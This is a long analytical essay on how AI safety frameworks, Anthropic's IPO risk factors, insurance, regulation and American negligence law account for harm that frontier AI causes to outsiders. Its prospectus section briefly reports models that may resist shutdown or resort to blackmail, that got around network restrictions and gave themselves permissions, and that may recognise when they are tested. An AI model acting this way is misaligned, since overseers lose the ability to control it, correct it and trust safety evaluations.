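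Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework listed capabilities that could lead to severe harm without countermeasures. Meta's framework, published the same month, described outcomes that would be devastating on a large scale and possibly irreversible. Meta promised to stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of these outcomes if the company could not reduce the danger. Neither framework gave totals for the harm.

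Companies revise these documents often, so the current thresholds may differ. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic updated its policy in August 2026 and that the policy covers risks including cyberattacks, autonomous capabilities, sabotage by AI and loss of human control.

None of these definitions specifies whose losses count. OpenAI's "economic damage" is broader than the "property" in SB 53, and could include a hospital's cancelled operations or a city's overtime bill. But OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times higher than SB 53's. The $1.2 billion attack on hospitals would pass xAI's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, unless thousands of patients died or suffered grave injury. The $25 billion outage would also fall short of OpenAI's threshold. Meta's list of scenarios included widespread economic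 damage through large-scale fraud, so the 110,000 small thefts that California might treat as separate incidents would fit that scenario.

Unlike California's definition, OpenAI's also did not exclude losses in equity value. Read literally, it would count Nvidia's loss of almost $600 billion in market value as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This hardly matters in practice, because OpenAI applies the definition to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and not to competition from a cheap rival model.

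A developer's safeguards can also depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would by then be small. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's word "uniquely" has much the same effect, because a model that adds nothing to what a rival already offers does not uniquely enable anything.

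This rests on a sound economic idea. A precaution is worth only the harm it prevents, and holding back a model prevents little if criminals can use another one. But suppose that the first company to release a dangerous model adds $10 billion to the world's expected losses, and each later one adds $1 billion. For each later company, a $2 billion safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevented, so four more companies could add $4 billion between them while each judged its own release acceptable. The reasoning also gives every developer a motive to believe that its rivals' models are dangerous.

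In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's long commentary on the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. These two positions would conflict if gaining that confidence took longer than a competitor needed to catch up.

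### The same dangers as investor risks

American securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would very likely consider important. Whether a possible future event is material depends on how probable it is and how much it would affect the company.

A disaster that harms outsiders therefore belongs in a prospectus because of what it would do to the company. Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus, on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages for its risk factors when it listed in June.

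Many of the harms in the prospectus would also fit a safety framework. Anthropic tells investors that criminals could use its models to develop weapons or attack computer systems, that the models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that a model helping to build its successor could pass on flaws that are hard to find. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they did not have.

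Lawsuits are the most direct way for such harm to reach shareholders. An agent with access to a customer's systems might delete data or move money. Anthropic warns that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Courts have not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, which could determine whether a victim has to prove carelessness. A cap in a contract with the customer also does not ordinarily bind people who never signed it. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic is already defending a suit in which advocacy groups allege that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

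Government action can cost shareholders money even when no victim sues. A September draft of the prospectus cited the export controls that had made Anthropic withdraw two models in June and a presidential order that federal agencies stop using its models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic warned that similar measures could recur and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome.

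An AI company's reputation can suffer even when it has done nothing wrong. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier model could turn the public against the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A rival's carelessness is therefore a risk to shareholders. The careless rival also bears only part of the harm from its own accident, because its competitors lose customers and face new restrictions too.

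None of these channels makes a developer's losses proportional to the harm it causes. The June restrictions interrupted sales even though no billion-dollar disaster had prompted them. An agent that slowly corrupted the records of a thousand small firms might cost its developer nothing if nobody traced the errors to the agent. A developer that manages its investor risks well will therefore worry more about harm that is visible and can be traced to it than about harm in general.

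### Insurance, indemnities and the unpaid remainder

National Law Review quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the industry as a whole, may have the capacity or expertise to cover losses from a catastrophe. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy cover for certain AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. For shareholders, this means the company's own money would be used first to pay for such losses.

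Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was using its own resources to help fund the settlement.

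Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to pay somebody else's liabilities, so it can turn a third party's claim against a customer into a loss for the developer. For example, under the commercial terms Anthropic introduced in January 2024, it would defend a paying customer if a copyright owner sued over text that Claude had produced, subject to exclusions such as deliberate misconduct or changes the customer had made. The promise also covered claims over patents, trade secrets and trademarks, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The terms made no similar promise for claims by people whom an agent had physically injured. Anthropic therefore had a contractual reason to worry about publishers' losses, but not about those of an injured hospital patient.

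In the prospectus's insurance warning, Anthropic describes only its own losses, writing that gaps in cover could end up "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses". Once damages exceed everything the company owns, it is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the rest. A catastrophe that does $20 trillion of damage is therefore no worse for investors than one that does $2 trillion, if both destroy the company. Emergency spending by a city or a national health service matters to investors only if the government can recover the money from the company. Materiality gives Anthropic no reason to estimate the damages it couldn't pay or the emergency spending the government couldn't recover.

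thezvi observes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, the commentary sets aside the possibility that AI kills everyone, because in that case both investments perform identically. This is a joke, but it is also how a rational investor would treat the matter.

Shareholders pay for Anthropic's safety work. In the September draft, the company called this work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear but gave no figure for its cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. A company should expect unclear returns when much of the benefit goes to people outside it.

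### Is the company's own stake enough?

Some people think a developer needs no outside rule to make it careful, because it would lose so much in an accident. Anthropic and its founders, for example, have a lot to lose. The company's shares opened at a price that valued it at about $2 trillion, and Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent between them, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

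In the outage example, the developer lost only $0.5 billion in repairs and refunds, so it declined to spend $50 million on measure A. If it were instead worth $2 trillion and the outage would cut its share price by 5 percent, its owners would stand to lose $100 billion, four times the total damage to society. They would buy both measure A and measure B, and would even pay for precautions that cost nearly $4 for every dollar of harm prevented. The share price would also fall within hours, without a judge having to decide what care was due.

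Customers may reward caution before anything goes wrong. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can understand and control, so building safe AI and selling it go together. Anthropic made the same case to investors in its draft prospectus, saying that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. The threat of regulation also gives the whole industry a reason to avoid a scandal. Executives do sometimes hold back. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld a new model in September 2026 after poor results in safety evaluations.

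This argument works well for moderate-sized accidents that the public can trace to a developer. It weakens as the harm grows, because owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, owners with $2 trillion to lose take at most a fifth of that cost into account. They will reject any precaution that prevents less than $5 of expected harm per dollar spent, including many that would be worth the money to society as a whole.

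Concern for its value can also lead the company to take risks. Suppose a release has a 90 percent chance of raising that value from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion, and a 10 percent chance of destroying the company and leaving other people with $10 trillion in uncompensated losses. The owners' expected gain is $250 billion and other people's expected loss is $1 trillion, so the release is a bad idea unless users gain more than the $750 billion difference. Yet a board that cared only about its shareholders would approve it. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it successfully uses its models to build better ones. If investors believe that, delays will lower the share price, as a disaster would.

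The $2 trillion would not be available to pay victims either. Most of it reflects profits that investors expect, and those expectations would vanish in a catastrophe. Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The share offering and a private sale in November added roughly $105 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion before any later spending. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, so in a bankruptcy, victims might have to compete with suppliers for whatever was left.

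Defenders of the own-stake argument can reply that executives and their families would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, and that some executives may care about strangers. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, which lets them forgo profits that other shareholders would prefer to take. Their control may well make a difference, but that depends on who the founders are. A company run by other people could have the same amount at stake and behave quite differently.

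An owner's expected loss also depends on how likely they think the loss is. An owner who could lose $2 trillion but puts the chance at one in a million has an expected loss of $2 million. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google so that he could speak openly about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, dismisses such fears as overblown.

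### When the regulator and the developer disagree

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a government can do about such disagreement. In their mathematical model, a single developer has finished an algorithm and can sell it to N households over two periods. The algorithm is worth u to each user, after subtracting any risk to that user, and the developer, as a monopolist, charges the full u.

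Each user also imposes a cost on every household, including those that never bought the algorithm. Nobody knows how large this cost is. Let s be society's estimate of the cost that one user imposes on one household, and let d be the developer's estimate, which is lower or at most equal. The developer bears the cost too, in a proportion χ, which is 0 if it is unaffected and 1 if it suffers as much as a single household. Without regulation, it releases the algorithm to everybody at once if

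u ≥ χ × d

whereas a government that counts everyone's losses would do so only if

u ≥ (N + χ) × s.

In a country with millions of households, N is far larger than χ, so the developer counts only a tiny part of the harm, and it underestimates that part. The model leaves out reputation and lost sales. This omission favors neither side of the argument about the company's stake, and including them would not remove the disagreement over how likely the harm is.

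When the expected cost is too high for a full release, it can still make sense to sell to a limited group first, as a beta test. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but each participant also adds to the harm. In the second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it.

The textbook remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. The government could collect the tax afterwards, based on the actual damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risks. But a developer that is optimistic about the risks expects to pay little, and so releases too much.

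The government could instead tax the developer in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This largely solves the problem after the beta test, because the tax can make the developer withdraw a harmful algorithm whatever the developer believes. But an optimistic developer still wants to run the beta test on too many people, because it expects good news from the test and values it more highly than the government does.

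In an invented example, an algorithm is worth $10 per period to each of a million people. The government thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be harmless or to cost other people a total of $30 per user, so its expected harm is $15 per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at one in six, which makes the expected harm $5.

If the government charges for damage after it happens, the developer immediately sells to all one million people. It expects to make $5 on each, while the government expects society to lose $5 on each. If the government instead charges $15 per user in advance, the developer loses $5 on each test participant but believes there is a five-in-six chance of a profitable release later. The government puts that chance at one in two. Suppose the periods during and after the test count equally, and the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of the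 population in the test. The best test by the government's estimate then has 250,000 participants, but the developer would choose about 694,000.

To correct this, the government would have to tax tests by more optimistic developers more heavily. But it can't observe optimism, and a developer that knew how the tax worked would pretend to be worried to pay less. A single rate for all developers can be right only on average, so some would test on too many people and others on too few.

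Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it permits only a test, or "sandbox", with a maximum number of participants (250,000 in the example). Every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants to test on at least that many people and stops at the limit. The regulator therefore does not need to know their beliefs. After the test, it approves the algorithm if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone, and otherwise orders its withdrawal. In the model, the rule reaches the social optimum, which no flat tax per user can do. A tax could imitate the rule only by confiscating the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the approved number.

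The two-stage rule also works when the developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues test this in a version of their model where everyone holds the same beliefs and taxes can't exceed sales revenue. Billing the developer afterwards then fails in both periods, as strict liability does for a judgment-proof company. Charging in advance works in the second period but not in the first. A cap on the number of users doesn't depend on the developer's wealth.

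These results rest on assumptions that suit some AI risks better than others. One is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which is reasonable for political polarization or mass fraud. But a single user with a biological weapon can cause a catastrophe, so restricting a model to 250,000 people might hardly reduce that danger, and a test without such a user would not reveal it. The results also depend on the test producing reliable information. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that models may recognise when they are being tested, which seriously limits its ability to judge their safety.

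Withdrawal must also be possible. If a release is irreversible, as it is once a model's weights are freely available, there is no second stage and the regulator can only permit or forbid the release. The assumption that developers are never more worried than the regulator also matters, because a more pessimistic company might choose a smaller test than the regulator wants, and a maximum test size cannot make it recruit more people. Finally, the rule is optimal given the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is correct, the rule delays or blocks something useful.

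The same economists reached a different recommendation in an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023). They assumed that the developer and society agreed about the risks. But in their model the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm, and the more novel it was, the more uncertain the harm to others. A test with even a tiny number of participants revealed that harm completely.

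In that model, regulatory approval alone was not enough, because developers still had an incentive to build algorithms that were too risky. Full liability was enough on its own if the developer could pay, but limited liability was not. The 2023 recommendation was therefore to require tests for harm to others and also hold developers liable. This combination came close to the optimum even under limited liability, provided that testing was cheap. It also meant that developers did not have to wait for a regulator's permission.

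The change between the versions comes partly from the disagreement over risk, which makes liability less reliable, and partly from the 2026 version's starting point, where the developer has already designed its algorithm. The two-stage rule therefore does not have to influence what the developer builds. If developers can still choose how risky a model to train, the 2023 objection to relying on approval alone remains, and a regulator would need a way to make them count other people's losses before training begins.

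## American negligence law: which losses a court counts

The prospect of a lawsuit is one general way the United States already makes developers count other people's losses. Negligence law applies to AI companies as it does to everyone else, without new legislation. But it covers fewer losses than one might expect. Courts leave some losses out of the standard of care and include others that no one ever has to pay for.

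### The developer's own losses

Judge Learned Hand set out the rule that bears his name in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A company must take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P stands for the reduction in probability. Judges seldom write the formula out, and the standard jury instructions in most states omit it, as Porat (2011) concedes in *Misalignments in Tort Law*. His argument needs only that courts weigh burden against risk in some way.

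The formula does not specify whose losses L includes. Cooter and Porat (2000), in *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?*, found that American courts count only the risk to other people. In a 1993 case, a shipowner sued the city of Milwaukee after a ship collided with the slip where it was berthed. The collision also damaged the slip, but the judge, Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, discussed only the risk to ships. In 2011, Porat could cite only one decision in which anyone had argued that risk to oneself should count, an Israeli ruling about a bus company.

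Suppose an accident would cost the developer $1 billion and other people another $1 billion. A $15 million precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save each side $10 million in expected losses.

| Who decides | Saving counted | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court that counts others' risk | $10M | $15M | Not required |
| The developer, if it owes nothing | $10M | $15M | Not bought |
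| Society | $20M | $15M | Worth buying |
| The developer under strict liability | $20M | $15M | Bought |

The court and the company each count only half of the precaution's benefit, so each reasonably concludes that it costs too much. Strict liability solves this problem because the developer, if it has the money, expects to pay for both halves of the loss, and no court has to compare costs and benefits. The problem can return in product cases where the victim must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, because the court must then make that comparison.

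Cooter and Porat suggest a small fix in which courts subtract the developer's own saving from the burden. This leaves a "net burden" of $5 million to compare with the $10 million saved for others. The law would then require the precaution, and the developer would take it to avoid liability.

The problem gets worse when precaution comes in small steps. Suppose each week of testing costs $3 million, and the first week cuts the chance of the same accident by one percentage point, the second by half a point, the third by a quarter and the fourth by an eighth. The third week reduces expected losses by $5 million in total but by only $2.5 million for other people, so a court would require two weeks of testing when three would be best for society. The legal standard is always too low when precaution can be finely adjusted, whereas with a single all-or-nothing precaution it is too low only if the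 cost falls between the savings to other people and the total savings.

However, a company's own exposure should raise the care it owes to strangers only where it has no cheaper way to protect itself. Suppose a $1 million backup would eliminate the developer's own billion-dollar loss. The developer should then buy the backup and skip the $15 million precaution, which would prevent only the $10 million of harm to others. Cooter and Porat make the same point about a driver, who should slow down if his seat belt is broken but should fasten it instead if he has merely neglected to.

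Porat argues that a court can count a company's own risk without being paternalistic, because the duty still exists to protect other people and a precaution that also reduces the company's own losses is less of a burden on it. A more practical worry is that defendants would understate their own possible losses. Even an understated figure would improve on the current practice of treating those losses as zero, and a developer that had described them to investors would find them hard to deny in court.

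American negligence law may already be moving toward counting the risks people pose to themselves as well as to others. In its Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, the American Law Institute accepted in 2010 that both should count, citing Cooter and Porat. California's standard jury instruction defines negligence as a failure to prevent harm "to oneself or to others", but this is weak evidence because the wording also has to cover plaintiffs who were careless about their own safety.

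For frontier AI, leaving out the developer's own losses matters most when the developer and outsiders stand to lose similar amounts. In the earlier outage example, the developer bore only $0.5 billion of the $25 billion loss, so leaving out its share lowered L by 2 percent. At the other extreme, a developer with $100 billion of market value at stake already has a strong incentive to take care, even without liability. A court that accepted the argument for counting the developer's losses would have to exclude sales that merely moved to a rival.

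### Risks that set the standard and losses that someone pays for

In most negligence cases, the court counts the same risk when it sets the standard of care and when it awards damages. If a precaution costs 7 and prevents an expected harm of 10, the court finds the company careless for skipping it and makes it pay for the harm. Porat calls this the alignment principle and calls exceptions to it misalignments. One misalignment involves the developer's risk to itself. The careless company bears every loss, but the court considers only some of those losses when it sets the standard. In the other four misalignments, the problem arises mainly when the court calculates damages.

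For AI, proof of causation creates the most important gap between the losses a court counts in deciding how careful a developer should have been and the losses the developer pays for. A plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a faulty medical model raises the number of deaths from an illness from 100 to 140, and nobody can tell which 40 it caused. The chance that the model caused any given death is 40 in 140, or 29 percent, so every family loses its case. The developer pays for none of the 40 deaths, although the court would have counted all of them in judging the developer's care. If the number had instead risen to 210, the chance would be 52 percent, and the developer would pay for all 210 deaths after causing 110. Porat favors partial awards in some cases of this kind. In the first example, paying each of the 140 families 29 percent of its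 loss would make the developer's total payment match the harm it caused.

Courts expect a driver to take the same care in a poor neighborhood as in a rich one, but they award more for injuring someone with a high salary. A company that based its precautions only on the damages it expected to pay would therefore have more reason to protect the agents it sells to hospitals in wealthy districts than those it sells to hospitals in poor ones.

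Damages can also be too high. A triage program might raise the risk of one complication by three percentage points and lower the risk of an equally serious one by two. If a cheap fix was available, the developer was careless about a net increase of one point. But a patient who suffers the first complication can recover full damages, so the developer pays for all three points of risk. Porat would cut the award by two-thirds to match the net increase.

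His last case concerns people who were not the reason the conduct was considered careless. Suppose an employer should have installed railings because a few employees are disabled. A court may refuse to compensate an able-bodied employee who fell because there was no railing, even though the danger to that employee helped make railings worth the money.

Porat thinks damages that are too low are a more serious problem than damages that are too high, because a careful company is not liable and so avoids an excessive award. A low award can still be enough to make a company careful, as in the outage example, but not when it leaves out most of the loss.

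It is often unclear whether courts count losses for which nobody can recover damages when they decide whether a company was negligent. Porat gives the example of a precaution that costs 7 and prevents a harm of 10, half of it emotional distress, for which courts rarely award damages. A company that skips the precaution is negligent if distress counts, because 7 is less than 10, but not if only the other 5 counts. Porat is not certain which answer courts would give. It is similarly unclear whether they would count lost income, which accounts for most of the damage when computers fail. A court will also reach the question only if someone with a compensable loss sues.

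### Lost sales without broken property

The economic loss rule usually bars a negligence claim for purely financial harm. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company chartering the ship couldn't use it during the repairs. The Supreme Court denied the charterer compensation because its loss came only through its contract with the ship's owner. If the accident had damaged the charterer's own cargo, the charterer could have claimed for the cargo and for the business it lost as a result.

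California's Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger accident in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, and thousands of residents left their homes. Local businesses that had lost customers sued the gas company on behalf of all businesses within five miles. The court rejected their claim because it saw no principled reason to stop at five miles, or to compensate a shop but not its suppliers. But in 2021 the gas company and its parent agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion to residents who alleged illness and property damage.

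The rule limits lawsuits, since one accident can cost thousands of firms a little money each. It also has an economic justification, because part of what a closed shop loses goes to the shops its customers visit instead. This justification is weakest for a widespread outage, when no shop can take cards and sales are lost or delayed.

Suppose only $1 billion of the $20 billion that third parties lost in the outage example was bodily injury, damaged equipment and the resulting lost income. Under strict liability, measure A would cost the developer $50 million and save it $15 million, so the developer would not adopt it. Even if a court applying negligence counted every loss and declared A mandatory, the developer would still skip it, because skipping would cost an expected $30 million and complying would cost $55 million. A company with plenty of money would then behave like a judgment-proof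 one, because it would not be liable for most of the losses it caused others.

California makes exceptions where the defendant and the victim have a special relationship. In 1979, it allowed an airport restaurant to sue a contractor whose delays in renovating it had lost it business, though the two had no contract. The contractor knew exactly whose business depended on the work. A developer that builds an agent for one hospital might be in a similar position towards that hospital's patients, but it would be hard to say the same of every shop that uses a large hosting company.

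### Emergency crews and insurers

Governments face a separate obstacle when they try to recover the cost of emergency services. After railway tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed in Flagstaff, Arizona, the city evacuated the area and sued the railway for what the emergency response had cost. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled for the railway. Judge Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that taxpayers normally bear these costs, even when somebody's negligence made the services necessary. He reasoned that companies and their insurers had planned on that basis, so a legislature should decide whether to change the rule.

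Legislatures sometimes let governments recover the cost of public services. California lets public agencies recover the cost of fighting a fire from whoever negligently started it, and federal law makes polluters pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. Some courts also apply the rule against recovering these costs only to isolated emergencies. In 2002, Ohio's Supreme Court let Cincinnati pursue gun makers for police and medical costs because their alleged misconduct was continuing, unlike a single train derailment. A city might likewise be able to seek its costs over an AI product that steadily contributed to fraud, but it would probably have to pay for its own ambulances after a cyberattack that lasted one afternoon.

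Insurance payments are easier to recover. An insurer that pays for a hospital's ruined scanner can use its right of subrogation to sue whoever destroyed it, and the hospital's insurance usually doesn't reduce the damages the defendant owes. Subrogation can also make a lawsuit more likely. A clinic that lost $10,000 of equipment might not sue, but an insurer that had paid 10,000 such clinics would have $100 million at stake. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programs, also have legal rights to repayment when a patient recovers money from the person responsible, so injurers do pay for some public losses.

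An insurer that pays for a customer's loss acquires only the claim that the customer had. If the economic loss rule prevents a shop from suing over a lost day's trade, it also prevents the shop's insurer from suing. A liability cap in the customer's contract also limits what the insurer can recover.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some American emergency call centers lost their systems. Parametrix, a firm that models losses from computer outages, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent, which would leave those companies with at least $4.3 billion of the loss.

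The losses could reach CrowdStrike by several routes, each with its own obstacle.

| Who lost | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Contract, or gross negligence | Cap on damages |
| Customers' insurers | Subrogation | The customer's cap |
| Strangers who lost trade | Negligence | Economic loss rule |
| Public emergency services with no contract | Negligence | The Flagstaff doctrine |

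Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at single-digit millions of dollars, and they blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems. A $5 million cap would limit CrowdStrike's payment to about 1 percent of the loss Delta claimed.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Its claims included gross negligence, which means an extreme lack of care. Georgia law does not usually let a contract excuse gross negligence. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. She noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on even one computer. The ruling did not decide whether Delta's claims were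 true or whether CrowdStrike would have to pay more than the cap.

Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued it in a federal court in Texas. The judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their state-law claims. The judge therefore did not decide whether the economic loss rule barred those claims. A shopkeeper with the same kind of loss would still have had to overcome that rule.

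CrowdStrike changed its behavior without a court judgment. Its shares fell about 11 percent on the day of the outage, and it soon promised to release updates like the faulty one in stages, so that a bad one would reach only a few machines at first. Its own losses were enough to make it adopt a fairly cheap precaution, though only after the accident. They would give it much less reason to buy an expensive one that mainly benefited stranded passengers.

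### Agents that defraud and agents that blunder

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, asks how these doctrines would apply to the companies that build frontier models. He prefers negligence to strict liability but thinks existing negligence law leaves "remedial black holes".

Suppose an AI sales agent swindles a stranger because its developer tested it carelessly. A person who did this would have committed fraud, but the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone, and negligence law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose escaped parrot squawks about the markets. A passer-by who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, and courts have no obvious way to distinguish the two cases under current doctrine.

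In another of his examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database. It doesn't delete or break anything, but the company spends heavily on finding out what happened and securing its systems. A federal computer-crime statute might forbid the same intrusion by a person, but the company generally can't recover damages in tort.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill these gaps by borrowing from criminal law and from the law on deliberate wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release an agent that acts in ways that would be seriously unlawful for a person. A model's flagrant misbehavior would also be enough to get a case to a jury, without further proof that the developer was careless. He rejects a general duty to prevent economic loss as too broad. A general duty to prevent severe distress would also be too broad, because developers might then owe damages for retiring a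 chatbot that users had grown attached to.

His proposal would help the victims of the fraud and perhaps the owner of the database. It would do less for the shops in the outage example, because an agent that sends out a bad configuration while trying to fix a fault commits no crime. Ramakrishnan suggests a second test, based on the clear safety expectations of users and third parties, and the agent's conduct in the outage might fail it. But a court would then have to decide how far down the chain of shops and hauliers the duty extended, a decision the economic loss rule exists to avoid.

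His main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Suppose a medical feature is worth $100 million to society, earns its developer $30 million, and causes $50 million of expected harm even with every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would withdraw it and society would forgo a net gain of $50 million. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable, in which case the feature would stay on the market and the people it injured would bear their own losses.

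Supporters of strict liability, including Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil, would rather keep the liability and subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers a particular question. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would still make its model refuse questions about them, however much public money it received. He thinks only a subsidy aimed at each useful capability would help, and he doubts any government could run one.

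Weil also argues that courts in negligence cases examine only the care a company took, so they can't find it negligent for releasing a model whose dangers nobody knows how to remove. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's Supreme Court that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Both may be right about different decisions, because a court can find that nobody should have sold a particular drug or released a particular model, but is much less likely to find that a developer should have sold half as many subscriptions.

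### Reasons not to look

Liability can also discourage a developer from learning what its models might do. Shavell saw this problem in research on safety improvements, and Ramakrishnan considers it especially serious for frontier AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. An internal test can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. It can also prove that the company knew of the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant.

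An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A model has a 10 percent chance of having a certain flaw, and the flaw, if present, has a 20 percent chance of causing $1 billion in compensable harm. The expected harm is therefore $20 million. If the developer never looks for the flaw, victims can prove their case only half the time, so the developer expects to pay $10 million.

A $2 million test would find the flaw, and a free adjustment would halve the risk, saving society $10 million. But victims could use the test report to win every case, so the developer's expected bill, including the test, would be $12 million. If juries also added $2 billion in punitive damages because of the report, the expected bill would rise to $32 million. The developer saves money by not testing, unless the results would lead it to cancel the release.

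Real cases are less one-sided, since a developer can present its tests as evidence of care and a plaintiff can argue that failing to test was negligent. Strict liability would not remove the problem, because plaintiffs would still have to prove causation and could still seek punitive damages. The need to prove causation can even favor the riskier way of releasing a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps records of who used it, but if it publishes the weights, victims of an attack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court can at least consider whether the developer was reckless in choosing how to release the model.

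Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. In the example, if damages were tripled for a developer that had not tested, and one that had tested were exempt from punitive damages, not testing would cost $30 million and testing would cost $12 million. He still doubts that changes to liability can fully remove the incentive not to investigate. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt, with outsiders checking that they do it properly.

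### Contracts and the people who never signed

Dean Ball, who co-wrote a paper on frontier regulation with Ramakrishnan, would move most of these disputes out of tort law. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he proposes that AI systems acting for developers and business customers negotiate contracts that divide the risk of each use. A florist might get generous promises of compensation, while a hospital might get much stricter terms. Developers that joined the system would get protection against tort claims.

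Ball thinks tort suits resemble a casino, where a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums, while a contract can guarantee payment. Contracts are more attractive for customers that understand what they are buying and can bargain than for those that can't. Ball acknowledges that software companies have long sold their products "as-is", disclaiming liability on terms that consumers have little power to change. Even Delta, a large company with its own lawyers, faces a liability cap that CrowdStrike puts at a tiny fraction of the loss.

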